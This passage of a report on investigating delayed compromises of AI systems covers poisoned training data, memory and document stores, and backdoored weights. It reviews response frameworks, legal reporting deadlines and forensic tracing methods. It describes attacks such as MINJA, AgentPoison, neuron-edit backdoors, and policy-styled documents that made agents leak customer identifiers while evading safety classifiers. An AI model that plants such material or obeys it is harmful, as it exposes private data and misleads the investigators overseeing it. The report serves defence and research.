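Meghnagi and colleagues come closer to the problem, starting with a company that discovers someone has been exploiting its assistant for three weeks. They want logs that connect events across several agents so that investigators can follow an attack from start to finish. Such logs only cover events after a company starts keeping them. The purchasing firm's logs began on 5 March, so its team would still have to decide how to treat everything older.

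### Saving evidence

CoSAI has the clearest rule on evidence, requiring "forensic copies before containment", including the model's weights and the embedding database. The order matters because CoSAI's containment measures for a model with memory include resetting the memory and purging the conversation history. A team that took these steps before making copies would destroy the planted entry, its timestamp and the conversations that show what it influenced. For a backdoor that counts appearances of its trigger, the team would also need the state of the running program, which CoSAI does not list.

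Microsoft's rule is "containment before investigation", with the investigation running in parallel. A team following this rule can still preserve evidence, because Microsoft's examples of containment (disabling a feature, filtering content and limiting access) don't erase stored data. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre similarly advises that containment should be reversible and should first stop ongoing harm. A team can switch the assistant off immediately, copy its stored data, and only then reset or delete anything.

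Nelson and colleagues leave the order to each organisation's own evidence procedures, but they warn against delaying containment to watch an attacker, who might use the time to get into other systems. That danger is small in the purchasing case, where the attacker has not logged in since January. The main drawback of taking a few hours to copy the data is that staff cannot use the assistant.

### Choosing a version to restore

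Nelson and colleagues say the team should check a backup for corruption and indicators of compromise (observable signs that an attack may have taken place) before restoring it. This works well for a malicious program that investigators have already identified. The purchasing firm's backup of 19 May would probably pass the check, because the false note is an ordinary, undamaged document.

OWASP tells teams to recompute the checksums of model files and replace suspect files with trusted versions. A checksum is a short value calculated from a file's contents. If it matches the recorded value, the file has not changed since that value was recorded. This check would reveal that an attacker had swapped the file, but it would not detect the problem in the firm's April model, which learned the false claim during an authorised training run and received its checksum afterwards.

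CoSAI refers to "safe snapshots", "trusted baselines" and "secure versions" without explaining how to recognise one. In a data poisoning attack, whether a version is safe depends on when the poisoned data was inserted.

OWASP also suggests setting a recovery point objective, which is the longest period of data loss an organisation can tolerate. The purchasing firm's last clean copy dates from 11 January, so if it had set an objective of one day, it could meet that objective quickly only by restoring a copy that still contained the note.

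### Finding what the compromise affected

OWASP gives the fullest instructions for assessing the extent of an incident. It asks the response team to determine the "blast radius", which includes every compromised model version, the affected datasets, the services that use the model's output and any other AI systems that receive its data. The team must also estimate how many users and business decisions the bad output influenced, such as approving fraudulent payments or misdiagnosing patients. In the purchasing case, the assessment would cover the April model, any sales chatbot built on it and the supplier's contract.

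OWASP looks for these connections in an inventory of AI systems and diagrams of how they are linked. A diagram shows that the model was trained on saved conversations, but not which conversations repeated the claim about the audit. Once the affected decisions are counted, someone still has to review them. OWASP's recovery steps for attacks on AI systems cover the model, its software and its monitoring, but don't include reviewing the contract again. CoSAI says the team should identify affected users and communicate with them, but doesn't say how far back to look.

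Meghnagi and colleagues would ask which documents and tools an attacker could reach from the compromised session, and which other systems trusted its output. These questions suit a hijacked conversation, but a planted document has no single compromised session, because it may have affected every conversation since January in which the assistant retrieved it.

Microsoft's second stage analyses patterns across "thousands of related items". That could find many answers that mention the audit, but it would have more trouble finding an answer that leaves out the usual safety check.

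### The Coalition's sample playbooks

CoSAI supplements its framework with six sample playbooks that people can follow and software can run, written in a standard format called CACAO. Each step specifies the next, so a reader can see where the response ends.

The playbook for poisoned training data has two working steps. Software scans one dataset for unusual labels or changes in distribution. A person then reviews the anomaly scores, compares them with known poisoning patterns and judges whether poisoning is likely. The playbook ends there, whatever the person decides. CoSAI labels it a detection playbook, so it presumably expects a different one to take over. The CACAO format allows one playbook to start another, but this one doesn't, and none of the other five deals with training data.

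The playbook for memory attacks takes the MINJA attack as its model and goes further:

1. Monitor newly saved memory entries for duplicates, changes in meaning or suspicious chains of reasoning.
2. If an entry looks suspicious, suspend access to that part of the memory and isolate the current session.
3. Alert the response team, and send it a snapshot of the memory, the logs and the attacker's suspected queries.
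4. Compare the entry with earlier harmless ones to confirm the attack.
5. Delete or relabel the bad entries, and retrain or reset the agent if the attack affected its planning.
6. Record the incident.

The playbook doesn't require anyone to find out which earlier sessions retrieved the entry or what the agent did in them. Its monitoring covers only new entries, so it would miss one saved before monitoring began. Copies are another gap, because agents in the MemoryDojo experiments often wrote new versions of a planted instruction in later sessions. CoSAI's own case study of MINJA warns that malicious reasoning may spread through shared memory, and that standard tests miss it unless someone asks about the right subject. The playbook has no step for either problem.

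Two playbooks deal with document stores. The first calls for monitoring catalogue items for suspicious new tags, removing any suspicious item from the index, having a person review it, and then rebuilding the index with fresh embeddings. The second, based on AgentPoison, calls for isolating suspicious records, having someone inspect them, deleting the contaminated ones and updating the index. Both include steps to repair the index built from contaminated records, but not to correct the answers the system has already given or any model trained on those answers.

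In the playbook for prompt injection, the response depends on where the malicious text turns up. If the text came from a user, the team suspends the session. If it came from a retrieved page, the team filters or removes the content, and if it was in the agent's settings, the team switches the agent off. The team then alerts the security team and records the incident.

CoSAI's sixth playbook covers a conventional break-in, in which an attacker steals credentials for a company's cloud storage. The team disables the credentials, then uses the access logs to establish how much data the attacker took, when, and from which addresses. It also notifies regulators and customers. This is the only one of the playbooks that includes steps for reconstructing past harm and telling the people affected.

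None of the samples has a step for making forensic copies before containment, though the framework's main text requires it. A company that loaded the samples into its response software unchanged would miss that step, which is the framework's best instruction for a delayed compromise.

### Fixed time limits

Many playbooks set targets in minutes or hours. OWASP's example for a critical incident is containment within 15 minutes, eradication within 4 hours and restored service within 8. PurpleSec's *AI Incident Response Playbook Template* also aims for containment within 15 minutes, and allows 24 to 48 hours to find the root cause. Nexus SecOps' *AI/ML System Incident Response Playbook* allows two hours for containment and 48 for recovery.

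A short time limit on containment is reasonable, since the purchasing firm can switch off its assistant without knowing what happened in January. The limit on eradication is harder to defend. OWASP defines eradication as removing the malicious component completely or dealing with the root cause, for example by cleaning the data or deploying a verified model. In four hours, the firm might delete the note and record the eradication as successful while the April model still contained the claim. A team whose managers judge it by time to eradication also has a reason to accept the first plausible start date.

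In the Nexus SecOps template, such limits conflict with the rest of the playbook. The template says that poisoning may have happened days or weeks before detection, and directs investigators to find out who changed the training data and when. Yet it sets a two-hour target for the time from the start of an incident to its detection, which a delayed compromise has missed by definition. It also sets a 48-hour target for recovery, but allows 24 to 72 hours to rebuild a compromised dataset and retrain, in a phase that begins at hour 24. The work would then finish between hours 48 and 96, so only a repair that took the minimum 24 hours would meet the target.

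### Whether existing practice is good enough

Microsoft argues that most fundamentals of incident response still hold for AI. Someone must be in command, the team should stop ongoing harm first, staff should feel free to raise concerns early, and the organisation should be open about what it knows and what it only suspects. The purchasing firm would benefit from all of these. Microsoft sets no time limit for its third stage, because the first two are meant to allow time for it, and expects some investigations to narrow the possible causes without isolating one.

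The NIST guide also allows a long investigation. Nelson and colleagues set no deadline for containment. They tell teams to weigh a quick recovery against a more thorough investigation, and they distinguish between emergency workarounds that last hours, temporary ones that last two weeks, and permanent solutions. They deliberately left out detailed procedures because these change too often and vary too much between organisations. A company could therefore follow the guide with a playbook that requires staff to contain the harm immediately and keep the case open until they establish when the compromise began.

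The pressure on responders to act quickly comes mainly from local playbooks, which turn the standards' general advice into fixed steps and times. OWASP presents its time limits only as an example. A company can change its own playbook.

The defence is weaker on the content of the steps. A team could follow the NIST guide carefully and still restore the backup of 19 May, because the recommended checks look for signs that a false sentence doesn't produce. A general guide can't describe every kind of AI data, and specialised guides exist to fill such gaps. CoSAI supplies the rule about copies and OWASP supplies the count of affected decisions, but a company has to combine them and add its own rule for when the start date is unknown.

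The specialists Gekker and colleagues consulted apparently think incident response frameworks and playbooks are worth developing. They ranked this work third among AI security priorities for cost-effectiveness, though it did not make their top ten for importance.

### Reporting deadlines

Laws on incident reporting set their own time limits. A company can change the targets in its playbook, but not these.

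| Law | Who must report | What starts the clock | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 33 | Organisations responsible for personal data | Becoming aware of a personal data breach | 72 hours, where feasible |
| EU NIS2 Directive, Article 23 | Operators in important sectors, such as energy and health | Becoming aware of a significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month after that notice |
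| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Establishing a likely causal link to a serious incident, with an outer limit that runs from awareness | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for the most widespread or disruptive cases |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Companies with publicly traded shares | Deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material to investors | Four business days |
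| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest AI models | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Learning of a safety incident, or having good reason to believe one occurred | 72 hours |

These are the limits as enacted, and not all of them apply yet. The GDPR has applied since 2018, the SEC rule since December 2023 and SB 53 since 1 January 2026. The RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. NIS2 applies through national laws, which some countries passed late.

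Under the AI Act's original timetable, Article 73 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for some and August 2028 for others. It also proposed extending the GDPR's 72-hour reporting deadline to 96 hours. Anyone handling an incident in the EU should check the current text of both laws before relying on these dates.

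All six deadlines run from when somebody learns or decides something, not from the insertion date. Suppose an attacker alters the memory of an EU hospital's assistant on 12 January so that it mixes up two patients' records, and the hospital realises this on 3 June. Its GDPR notice is due by 6 June, just as it would be if the attacker had altered the memory on 2 June. A regulator may still ask whether a hospital that noticed nothing for 142 days had adequate security.

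A long dormancy makes the notice harder to write. The GDPR asks for the approximate number of people affected, where possible. If the attack had instead affected the records of every patient the assistant dealt with, at 40 different patients a day, counting from the first visible error on 20 May would give 14 × 40 = 560 people. Counting from 12 January would give 142 × 40 = 5,680. The hospital may not know on 6 June which figure is right.

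The laws allow for some of this uncertainty. Under the GDPR, organisations can give the regulator information in phases, and the AI Act permits an incomplete first report. The SEC asks for the material aspects of an incident's "nature, scope, and timing", but a company that doesn't yet know them can say so and amend its filing later. So the hospital would do better to report a range and explain how far back its records go than to give 560 as a firm figure. Under NIS2, the final report must also cover the likely root cause, but an operator still dealing with the incident when the report is due can file a progress report instead.

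Article 73 also prohibits a provider from altering the AI system during its investigation, before informing the authorities, in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Deleting memory entries or retraining the model could do that, which is another reason to follow CoSAI's sequence and make copies first.

Some delayed compromises would trigger none of these reporting deadlines. A false statement about a supplier's safety audit is not personal data, and a purchasing assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk under the AI Act, so the purchasing firm might not have to report anything unless its shares are publicly traded and the loss is large. SB 53 covers unauthorised changes to a model's weights only if they result in death or bodily injury. A developer that found a dormant backdoor before it hurt anyone would not have to report it under that part of the law. CoSAI says that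 attacks on a model's integrity are breaches even when their effect is indirect, but each law has its own definition of a breach. Meghnagi and colleagues sensibly suggest working out which reporting rules apply to each AI system before an incident.

### How long organisations must keep logs

Article 19 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the systems' automatically generated logs for at least six months. This is one of the rules the Commission proposed to postpone. In the United States, the White House budget office told federal agencies in a 2021 memo, M-21-31, to keep most kinds of log for 12 months in searchable storage and another 18 months in an archive. The memo does not apply to private companies.

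Either period would have helped the purchasing firm, which deleted its logs after 90 days. Six months of logs on 3 June would have reached back to early December and included the upload on 12 January. But if the supplier's contract had come up for renewal in August, six months of logs would no longer have included the upload. Under the federal period, the firm would have kept that entry for two and a half years.

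Keeping logs for longer helps only if they record the right events. Article 19 applies to what the AI system itself records, and the upload might appear only in the log of a separate file server. The federal memo was written for conventional records such as logins and network traffic. These records could show that someone used the contractor's account in January, but not which answers drew on the note. OWASP's *2. Input threats* lists the source, author and time of every entry an agent saves to its memory only as details that logs "may include".

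Privacy rules, however, limit how long a company may keep prompts, which often contain personal information. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend strict access controls, a time limit on storage and masking of personal details where feasible. Even a long time limit may be too short for training data, because a developer may train a model this year on pages that somebody altered several years ago.

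## Tests of methods for tracing the cause

Better logs would have shown the purchasing firm what its assistant retrieved on 20 May, but someone would still have to work out what caused the bad advice. The cause could be a document in the store, a conversation used in the April training run, or something in the model before the firm adopted it. Researchers have built methods for searching each of these places. They usually test a method by planting harmful material and counting how often the method finds it. Such tests do not show whether the firm could also use the method to learn that the note arrived on 12 January.

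The methods a team can use depend on which parts of the system it can access. As Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) explain in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, a developer can examine a model's weights and training data. A company that deploys someone else's model usually has only the logs, prompts and document store, and an outside regulator may only be able to send questions and record the answers. They add that investigators should consider whether anyone attacked the system at all, since a model that works as designed can still give a harmful answer.

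### From behaviour to training examples

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to something a model did. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) applied this to attacks on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. The investigator starts with one input that the attack made the classifier get wrong. The tool groups the training examples by their effect on the model's weights and uses a quick form of unlearning to remove one group's influence. If the attack still works, the tool rules that group out and divides up the rest. It repeats this until only the poisoned examples remain.

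In tests on images and malware, over 98% of the examples the tool flagged were poisoned, and it flagged about 97% of all the poisoned examples. It needs the whole training set and a copy of the model that it can alter. It may work less well on language models because it relies on unlearning, which often failed to remove poisoned behaviour in experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues.

Many attribution methods for language models compare gradients. The gradient of a training example lists, for every weight, how far and in which direction training on that example would push it. An investigator can compute a gradient for a harmful answer too, by treating the answer as a training example, and then compare the two:

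score = gradient of the training example · gradient of the harmful answer.

The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. A high score means training on the example would push the model towards giving the harmful answer. A more exact calculation, called an influence function, also accounts for how the weights interact, but it requires too much computation for large models.

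Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, reduced the computation needed for the simple comparison enough to use it on large fine-tuning sets. They used only the last four blocks of the model and compressed the gradients, which let them process 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors. They tested the method on models that gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming after being fine-tuned on insecure code. A search for similar wording would not connect those answers with the code. The test compared 6,000 insecure examples with 6,000 closely matched secure ones.

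With a Mistral model, a randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time. With a Qwen model the figure was 60.4%, when guessing would give 50%. Even the better figure would leave an investigator with a long list. If one culprit were hidden among 939,343 examples, the number of innocent examples scoring above it would be, on average,

(1 − 0.865) × 939,343 ≈ 127,000.

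The real number might be smaller, because ordinary examples may be easier than these matched pairs to distinguish from an example that caused the problem. Reddy and colleagues used the scores mainly to filter data. They removed the 20% of examples most closely aligned with unsafe answers, about 188,000, and models trained on the rest were harder to attack. A developer can discard that many examples as a precaution, but the same scores would not be enough evidence to accuse a contributor.

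The result also depends on how the investigator describes the behaviour. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) includes a test in which the same trigger appears in poisoned and innocent examples and causes a wrong answer only in certain contexts. A search for the trigger would return both kinds of example, so the attribution method has to separate them. In the paper's tests with wrong answers and mismatched explanations, the best description of the behaviour depended on the attribution method and on the kind of corruption, which an investigator doesn't know in advance.

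*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one family of methods may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their claim. If the purchasing firm and its contractor had a dispute, they would do well to agree on the method before anyone ran it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise treating attribution scores and weight comparisons as indicators rather than automatic proof.

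In federated learning, nobody holds all the training data, because many participants train on their own data and send only the resulting model changes to a central server. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, trace an attack to the participants responsible.

None of these methods produces a date, because a poisoned conversation has the same gradient whether the firm saved it in January or March. Once a method has found the conversation, the firm can look up when it saved it, and can check the training run's log to see when the conversation was used in training.

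### Comparing and scanning model weights

A developer who suspects tampering with a model file can compare it with a copy known to be good. Software subtracts each weight in one file from the corresponding weight in the other, and any non-zero results show where someone edited the model.

This comparison should reveal changes like the neuron edits that Microsoft described in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that the attack, called Lazarus, needs no retraining. It alters neurons that the model hardly ever uses, and the smallest edit changed six of them, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026). Song (2026), writing for the Korean news site Wikitree, reports that the coding agent Claude Code found most of the edits and that nobody had observed the attack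 in real use.

Comparing two versions of a model is much harder to interpret when legitimate training took place between them. The purchasing firm's April model differs from its March model because of everything it learned from the saved conversations, both true and false. The reference copy also has to be older than the compromise, because a backdoor present in both copies cancels out in the subtraction.

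Comparing two dated copies of a model narrows down when it was changed. If an edit is missing from the 1 March copy and present in the 1 April copy, someone made it between those dates. If the change is a backdoor that came from poisoned data, it entered the model during that interval, but the attacker may have planted the data earlier.

A developer with no clean copy can try a scanner. In February 2026, Microsoft described one that searches for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. It exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor:

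1. The scanner gives the model the special markers that normally structure a conversation, and collects the text the model produces. This text often contains fragments of the poisoned examples.
2. It extracts short strings that might be triggers.
3. It runs these strings through the model and measures the response. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and to make the output much more predictable. Part of a trigger often works as well, so the scanner does not have to find the exact string.
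4. It returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

Microsoft tested the scanner on open models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, both clean and with planted backdoors. In its announcement, Microsoft calls the scanner effective and its false-positive rate low, but gives no figures. The scanner needs the model's files, so a company that only rents access to a model can't use it. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and Microsoft warns that it may miss other kinds of backdoor. It was not designed for a case like the purchasing assistant's, in which the model has learned an ordinary false statement.

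The list of triggers has no dates either, but investigators could use the leaked text to find one. If the model reproduces part of a poisoned example, they can search their stored datasets for that passage and look up when the earliest copy arrived.

### From a wrong answer to a stored document

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a tool called RAGForensics for companies that control a document store but not the model. It needs a question, the wrong answer that a user reported, and permission to read and remove documents. It also needs ordinary access to the search software and a language model, but not to the internals of either. In its standard form it works as follows:

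1. Retrieve the five passages closest to the question.
2. Show each passage to a language model, together with the question and the reported answer. Ask whether the passage would lead to that answer, whether or not the answer is true.
3. Remove every passage that would, and search again so that others take their place.
4. Stop when the search has found five passages that do not support the answer.

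The researchers tested RAGForensics with three attacks on three public collections of questions and documents, using 50 wrong answers for each combination. They planted five poisoned passages for each question. The tool classified between 97.4% and 99.6% of passages correctly. It missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned passages and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the others. Its accuracy was still at least 96.4% when attackers who knew how it worked disguised their passages by adding the correct answer.

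The researchers also tested a simpler method, which a company without a forensic tool could try in an afternoon. They asked the model that had given the wrong answer which passages it had used. This method classified between 83.4% and 100% of passages correctly and was slightly more accurate than RAGForensics in two of the nine combinations.

RAGForensics should work well on the boiler manufacturer's false pressure limit. The engineer would enter the technician's question and the wrong figure, and the tool would probably return the bulletin. However, it would also return an honest but outdated bulletin, because it tests whether a passage supports the answer, not whether anyone meant to deceive. It also can't trace attacks that produce random wrong answers, because it needs a specific answer to look for.

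Zhang, Liu and colleagues recognise errors that did not come from a poisoned document by removing the flagged passages and asking the question again. If the same wrong answer comes back, they conclude that no attack caused it. This conclusion could be false at the purchasing firm, because the April model might repeat the claim about the audit even after the tool removed the note.

RAGForensics returns passages but not their dates, which the firm must look up in the store's records. It may return several passages, since assistants and agents often write copies of what they read. The earliest is the best candidate for the inserted passage, but only if the original is still in the store.

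### A false policy in shared memory

A team will use RAGForensics only if it suspects a document. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) argues that responders will often suspect the model instead, retrain it, and leave the harmful document in place.

Their test system had three agents with a shared, searchable memory. One gathered policies, another summarised them, and the third wrote a report for executives. After each session, the system saved the agents' outputs to the memory. The attacker could only upload a document. This document was written like a company policy, often citing real regulations, and led the agents to include customer or patient identifiers that the reports were supposed to leave out. The researchers prepared 70 such documents, 50 for finance and 20 for health records, and tested each among 90 genuine documents.

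Ahad and colleagues ran the system with and without each document. For the 65 documents that had an effect in the main test, the share of outputs that broke the rule rose by an average of 51 to 69 percentage points, depending on which of five open models ran the agents. The measurement of harm needs checking, because a text search found the forbidden field in only 19.5% of outputs, while a count that included a language model's judgements gave 87.7%. They explain that many outputs conveyed the identifier without using the field's name. A person should read a sample of the outputs to confirm this.

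A longer test covered 20 sessions, using 14 of the most effective documents with four models. By the fifth session, the share of outputs that obeyed the rule had fallen to about 19% of its first-session level, and it was still at that level in the twentieth. In 36 of the 56 combinations of document and model, every output broke the rule by the fifth session. These results show that the effect lasts, but they don't show dormancy, because most documents worked as soon as an agent retrieved them, and the three-month delay in the paper's opening example is hypothetical.

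### What the classifiers flagged

Ahad and colleagues checked the 70 documents and the resulting reports with four safety classifiers. Two of these, Granite Guardian and AprielGuard, flagged nothing, although AprielGuard was trained on memory poisoning. The paper reports that 65 documents evaded detection. Ahad and colleagues excluded the other five, which also passed these two classifiers, because the main model included the forbidden identifier just as often without them.

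The abstract also states that none of the four classifiers detected anything, but the paper's table shows that LlamaGuard flagged 20% of the final reports and WildGuard flagged 30%. According to the text, 54 documents passed all four classifiers, but if WildGuard flagged 30% of 70 reports, at most 49 could have passed.

The paper reports 510 checks in its abstract but 508 in its body. Both totals include 340 checks from the main test, but the text counts 168 from the longer test and a results table in the appendix gives 170. The 340 is also doubtful, because it is based on agents failing to retrieve a document ten times, and an incomplete list in the appendix shows 13 such failures. These discrepancies are small and don't change the finding that AprielGuard missed every document.

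The policy-like wording explains part of the failure. When the researchers rewrote five documents as bare commands, WildGuard flagged four, while AprielGuard and Granite Guardian, which had missed every false policy, flagged one each. All four classifiers did catch ten imitations of the earlier MINJA and AgentPoison attacks.

### Whether session logs can settle the question

Ahad and colleagues also present a theorem, arguing that for any series of session logs from a system with a poisoned memory, a misaligned model with a clean memory could produce an identical series. Someone who audits only the model therefore cannot tell whether the memory or the model is at fault.

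The proof replaces the false policy in the poisoned system's logs with harmless filler, then adjusts a second model to break the rule equally often. But the proof defines a log as including the text the agents retrieved, so the two logs differ: one contains a policy that calls for customer identifiers, and the other contains filler. The proof treats them as equivalent because the classifiers passed both texts. The theorem therefore holds only for an auditor who never reads the retrieved documents.

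In 59 of the 65 effective cases, the agent's recorded reasoning cited the false policy as authority for including the identifier. A responder who had kept and read that record would know which document to examine first.

The theorem concerns what an investigator can infer from existing records, so it doesn't apply to rerunning the system with an empty memory, which is a new experiment. Without the false policy, the sound model should stop breaking the rule, while the misaligned one in the proof would continue as before.

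An empty memory does not settle every case, however. A backdoor in the weights would also go quiet if its trigger was an innocent phrase in the memory. The reverse can happen too, as at the purchasing firm, where the poison has spread from the document store into the model. The firm would have to rerun both versions of its model:

| Model used in the rerun | With the false note in the store | Without the note or its copies |
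|---|---|---|
| March version | Bad advice | Sound advice |
| April version | Bad advice | Bad advice |

One would expect these results if the April model had learned the claim thoroughly. A team that tested only the April version would blame the model and might never look for the note. The March results show that the note was enough to cause the bad advice. This comparison requires the old model, which a company that rents its model may no longer be able to get.

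### Whether the attribution tool could have blamed the memory

The claim that an attribution system identified the model as the cause in all 64 harmful cases is based on methods from an earlier project, Who&When. Its paper, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), tested language models on logs of failed tasks from 127 systems of cooperating agents. The models had to name the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive mistake. The best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time, using models from 2025 or earlier.

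Every answer in that project consisted of an agent and a step. A memory store is neither, so the original methods could not have identified it as the cause. The "when" in the title refers to a position in the log, not a date. A log from 20 May contains no step from 12 January, so even a correct answer would not have given the purchasing firm the insertion date.

Ahad and colleagues adapted the three methods to distinguish between a faulty model and a poisoned memory, and renamed them:

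| Original method | Name in *The Misattribution Gap* | Answers in the 64 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | Log-correlation | "Memory" 32 times, "model" 32 times |
| Repeatedly choose the half of the log that contains the mistake | Log-counterfactual | "Model misalignment" 64 times |
| Read the log one step at a time | Chain-of-thought attention | "Memory ambiguous" 64 times |

At least one adapted method could therefore give the right answer, and did so half the time. The abstract reports only the method that was always wrong. In its original form, that method picks out a single step by a single agent from the log, so it is likely to identify the model as the cause. Ahad and colleagues also count "memory ambiguous" as a failure because they assume a company would then retrain the model, but a sensible responder might examine the memory instead.

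They calculate the probability of the 64 wrong answers arising by chance as

(1 − 0.535)^64 ≈ 5.2 × 10^−22.

This calculation assumes that the method should have been right 53.5% of the time, the accuracy reported in Who&When for identifying the right agent. But choosing among several agents is a different task from choosing between a model and its memory. The calculation also treats the 64 cases as independent, although they used similar documents in the same test system.

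The paper cites 31 organisations as evidence that companies retrain their models in vain. Microsoft found these organisations planting recommendations in other people's assistants, and its account includes no case of a victim retraining the wrong component. Responders may well make this mistake, but the paper does not show how often.

### Removing documents and running the task again

The paper's own tracing method is more useful to an investigator than its theorem. It is called Counterfactual Composition Testing, and it needs a working copy of the system and its memory:

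1. Run the task three times and check that the harm occurs at least twice.
2. Rank the stored documents by how often the agents retrieve them.
3. Remove the highest-ranked document and run the task three more times. If the harm no longer occurs at least twice, name that document as the cause.
4. Otherwise put the document back and try the next one.

The researchers tested the method on 25 attacks and 14 harmless cases. In one attack the harm did not recur, so there was nothing to trace. The method found the false policy in 21 of the remaining 24, or 87.5%, and raised no false alarms in the harmless cases. All three failures involved health records and the same model, gpt-oss-20b, which kept including patient identifiers after the policy was gone. Ahad and colleagues attribute this to clinical vocabulary that had accumulated in the memory.

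These figures come from the last of six runs. Over the six runs, the researchers changed the number of trials and replaced a test document. Two of the earlier runs each had one false alarm. The researchers present the sixth run as the first to meet all their targets, but the second, third and fourth had already met the targets for detection and false alarms. Fourteen harmless cases are also too few to establish a low false alarm rate. If the true rate were 19%, a test of this size would produce no false alarms about one time in twenty.

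The comparison with RAGForensics is even weaker. Ahad and colleagues report that it found none of the false policies, and explain that these pass content classifiers "by construction". That could explain why a safety filter would miss them, but RAGForensics checks whether a passage would lead to the reported answer, not whether it looks dangerous. A policy that calls for customer identifiers plainly supports a report that contains them. The baseline's score of zero therefore seems to follow from how the researchers framed the comparison. Their test statistic of 21.0 only reflects 21 successes against none. Someone would have to run RAGForensics as published to find out how it performs on these documents.

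RAGForensics may even do better than the removal test when several documents support the same answer, because it keeps each flagged passage out of the store while it searches for more. The removal test puts each document back before trying the next, so if two documents can each cause the harm, removing either one alone doesn't prevent it. The test could therefore fail with five poisoned passages per question, as in the RAGForensics experiments, or if an agent had saved a copy of the false policy. Ahad and colleagues suggest removing documents in combinations, but the number of possible combinations doubles with every document added.

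Even removing one document at a time can take many runs. With 91 documents, the worst case is 3 + (91 × 3) = 276 runs of the whole task. With 100,000 documents, it would be about 300,000 runs, although the responsible document should usually rank high enough to be tested early.

Ahad and colleagues also tested ways to catch or block false policies before an investigation is needed. One method flags documents that agents retrieve for unusually varied queries. It correctly separated 18 planted documents from 8 genuine ones, and none of 25 rewritten versions evaded it while still working as an attack. The researchers accept that an attacker could get around it with several documents that each match a narrower range of queries.

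Another defence labels every external document and strips certain instructions from it when an agent retrieves it. This blocked 107 of 110 attacks in one test, but in a test on health records it blocked only 1 of 16 attacks on two of the models, even though the labels stayed in place. Two existing defences did worse. FIDES lost its labels between sessions in 101 of 110 cases, and A-MemGuard missed half of the planted documents while blocking 8 of 10 genuine ones.

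### From a cause to a date

By default, the test system kept no record of where its documents came from. A responder who ran the removal test successfully would know which document to delete, but not who uploaded it or when. A document has the same effect on an answer no matter how long it has been in the store.

A team can also know when a compromise began without knowing its cause. Suppose a sign-in log shows that a stranger used the contractor's account on 12 January to upload 40 documents. The team still has to find out which of them changed the assistant's advice.

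Finding the cause therefore does not establish when it entered the system. Dating it also requires accurate records. If the purchasing firm's tool identifies the false note but the server move gave the note a February date, the firm may still restore a backup from late January that contains it.

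## Which records would establish the start date

The false note had a February date because the firm stored the date only as a property of the file, and copying the file to the new server replaced it. A separate log entry made on the day of the upload would still show 12 January. Such an entry is a provenance record, which lists where an item came from, who added it, when, and ideally what people or software later made from it. A team that has identified the item that caused an incident can look up when that item was added, but only if the organisation was already keeping such records at the time.

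### Which record fixes which date

| Record | What it should contain | Date it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Collection record for training data | A hash of each item, its source and the time of download | Insertion into the developer's dataset |
| Training manifest | The exact data, settings and starting model for each training run, and when it ran | Incorporation into a model |
| Upload record | The uploader, the time and a hash of each version of a document | Insertion into the document store |
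| Index history | The documents in each version of the index, and when that version went into use | Incorporation into the index |
| Retrieval record | The time of each answer and the identifiers of the documents and memories the model received | Earliest possible activation |
| Memory write record | The time, the session, the new text and the source it came from | Insertion, and usually incorporation |
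| Model version attestation | A verifiable link between an answer and the model, settings and retrieved data behind it | Activation, and the model responsible |

The detection date comes from ordinary paperwork, such as the complaint or support ticket in which somebody first reported the problem.

A hash is a checksum designed so that nobody can practically make a different file with the same value. If two developers downloaded the pictures from a dataset of web addresses at different times, comparing hashes would show which pictures differ, but not when an attacker changed the website. A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, so a billion of them would take up only 32 gigabytes. But a developer also needs the original text to search for altered copies of it, because nobody can read the text from its hash and changing one character produces a completely different value.

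The purchasing firm would benefit most from combining a training manifest with retrieval records. The manifest for 1 April would list the saved conversations used in that run, and the retrieval records would show in which of them the assistant had retrieved the false note. The firm could then leave out those conversations when it retrained, instead of discarding all 78 days. It would still have to look for conversations in which an employee had repeated the claim but the assistant had not retrieved the note.

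Retrieval records would also narrow the activation date, which nobody at the firm knows. The note could not have affected any answer before the software first retrieved it, and the model may have ignored it even then. CoSAI says an AI system should log the documents it retrieves, along with the time, user, model version and session identifier. It also recommends keeping the raw output, because a model may answer differently when an investigator repeats the question.

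For agent memory, an entry's source matters as much as the time it was written, because agents may save new copies of a planted instruction. If each copy carries the identifier of the entry or document it came from, an investigator can trace it back to the original. Without that identifier, the write record shows only when the copy was made.

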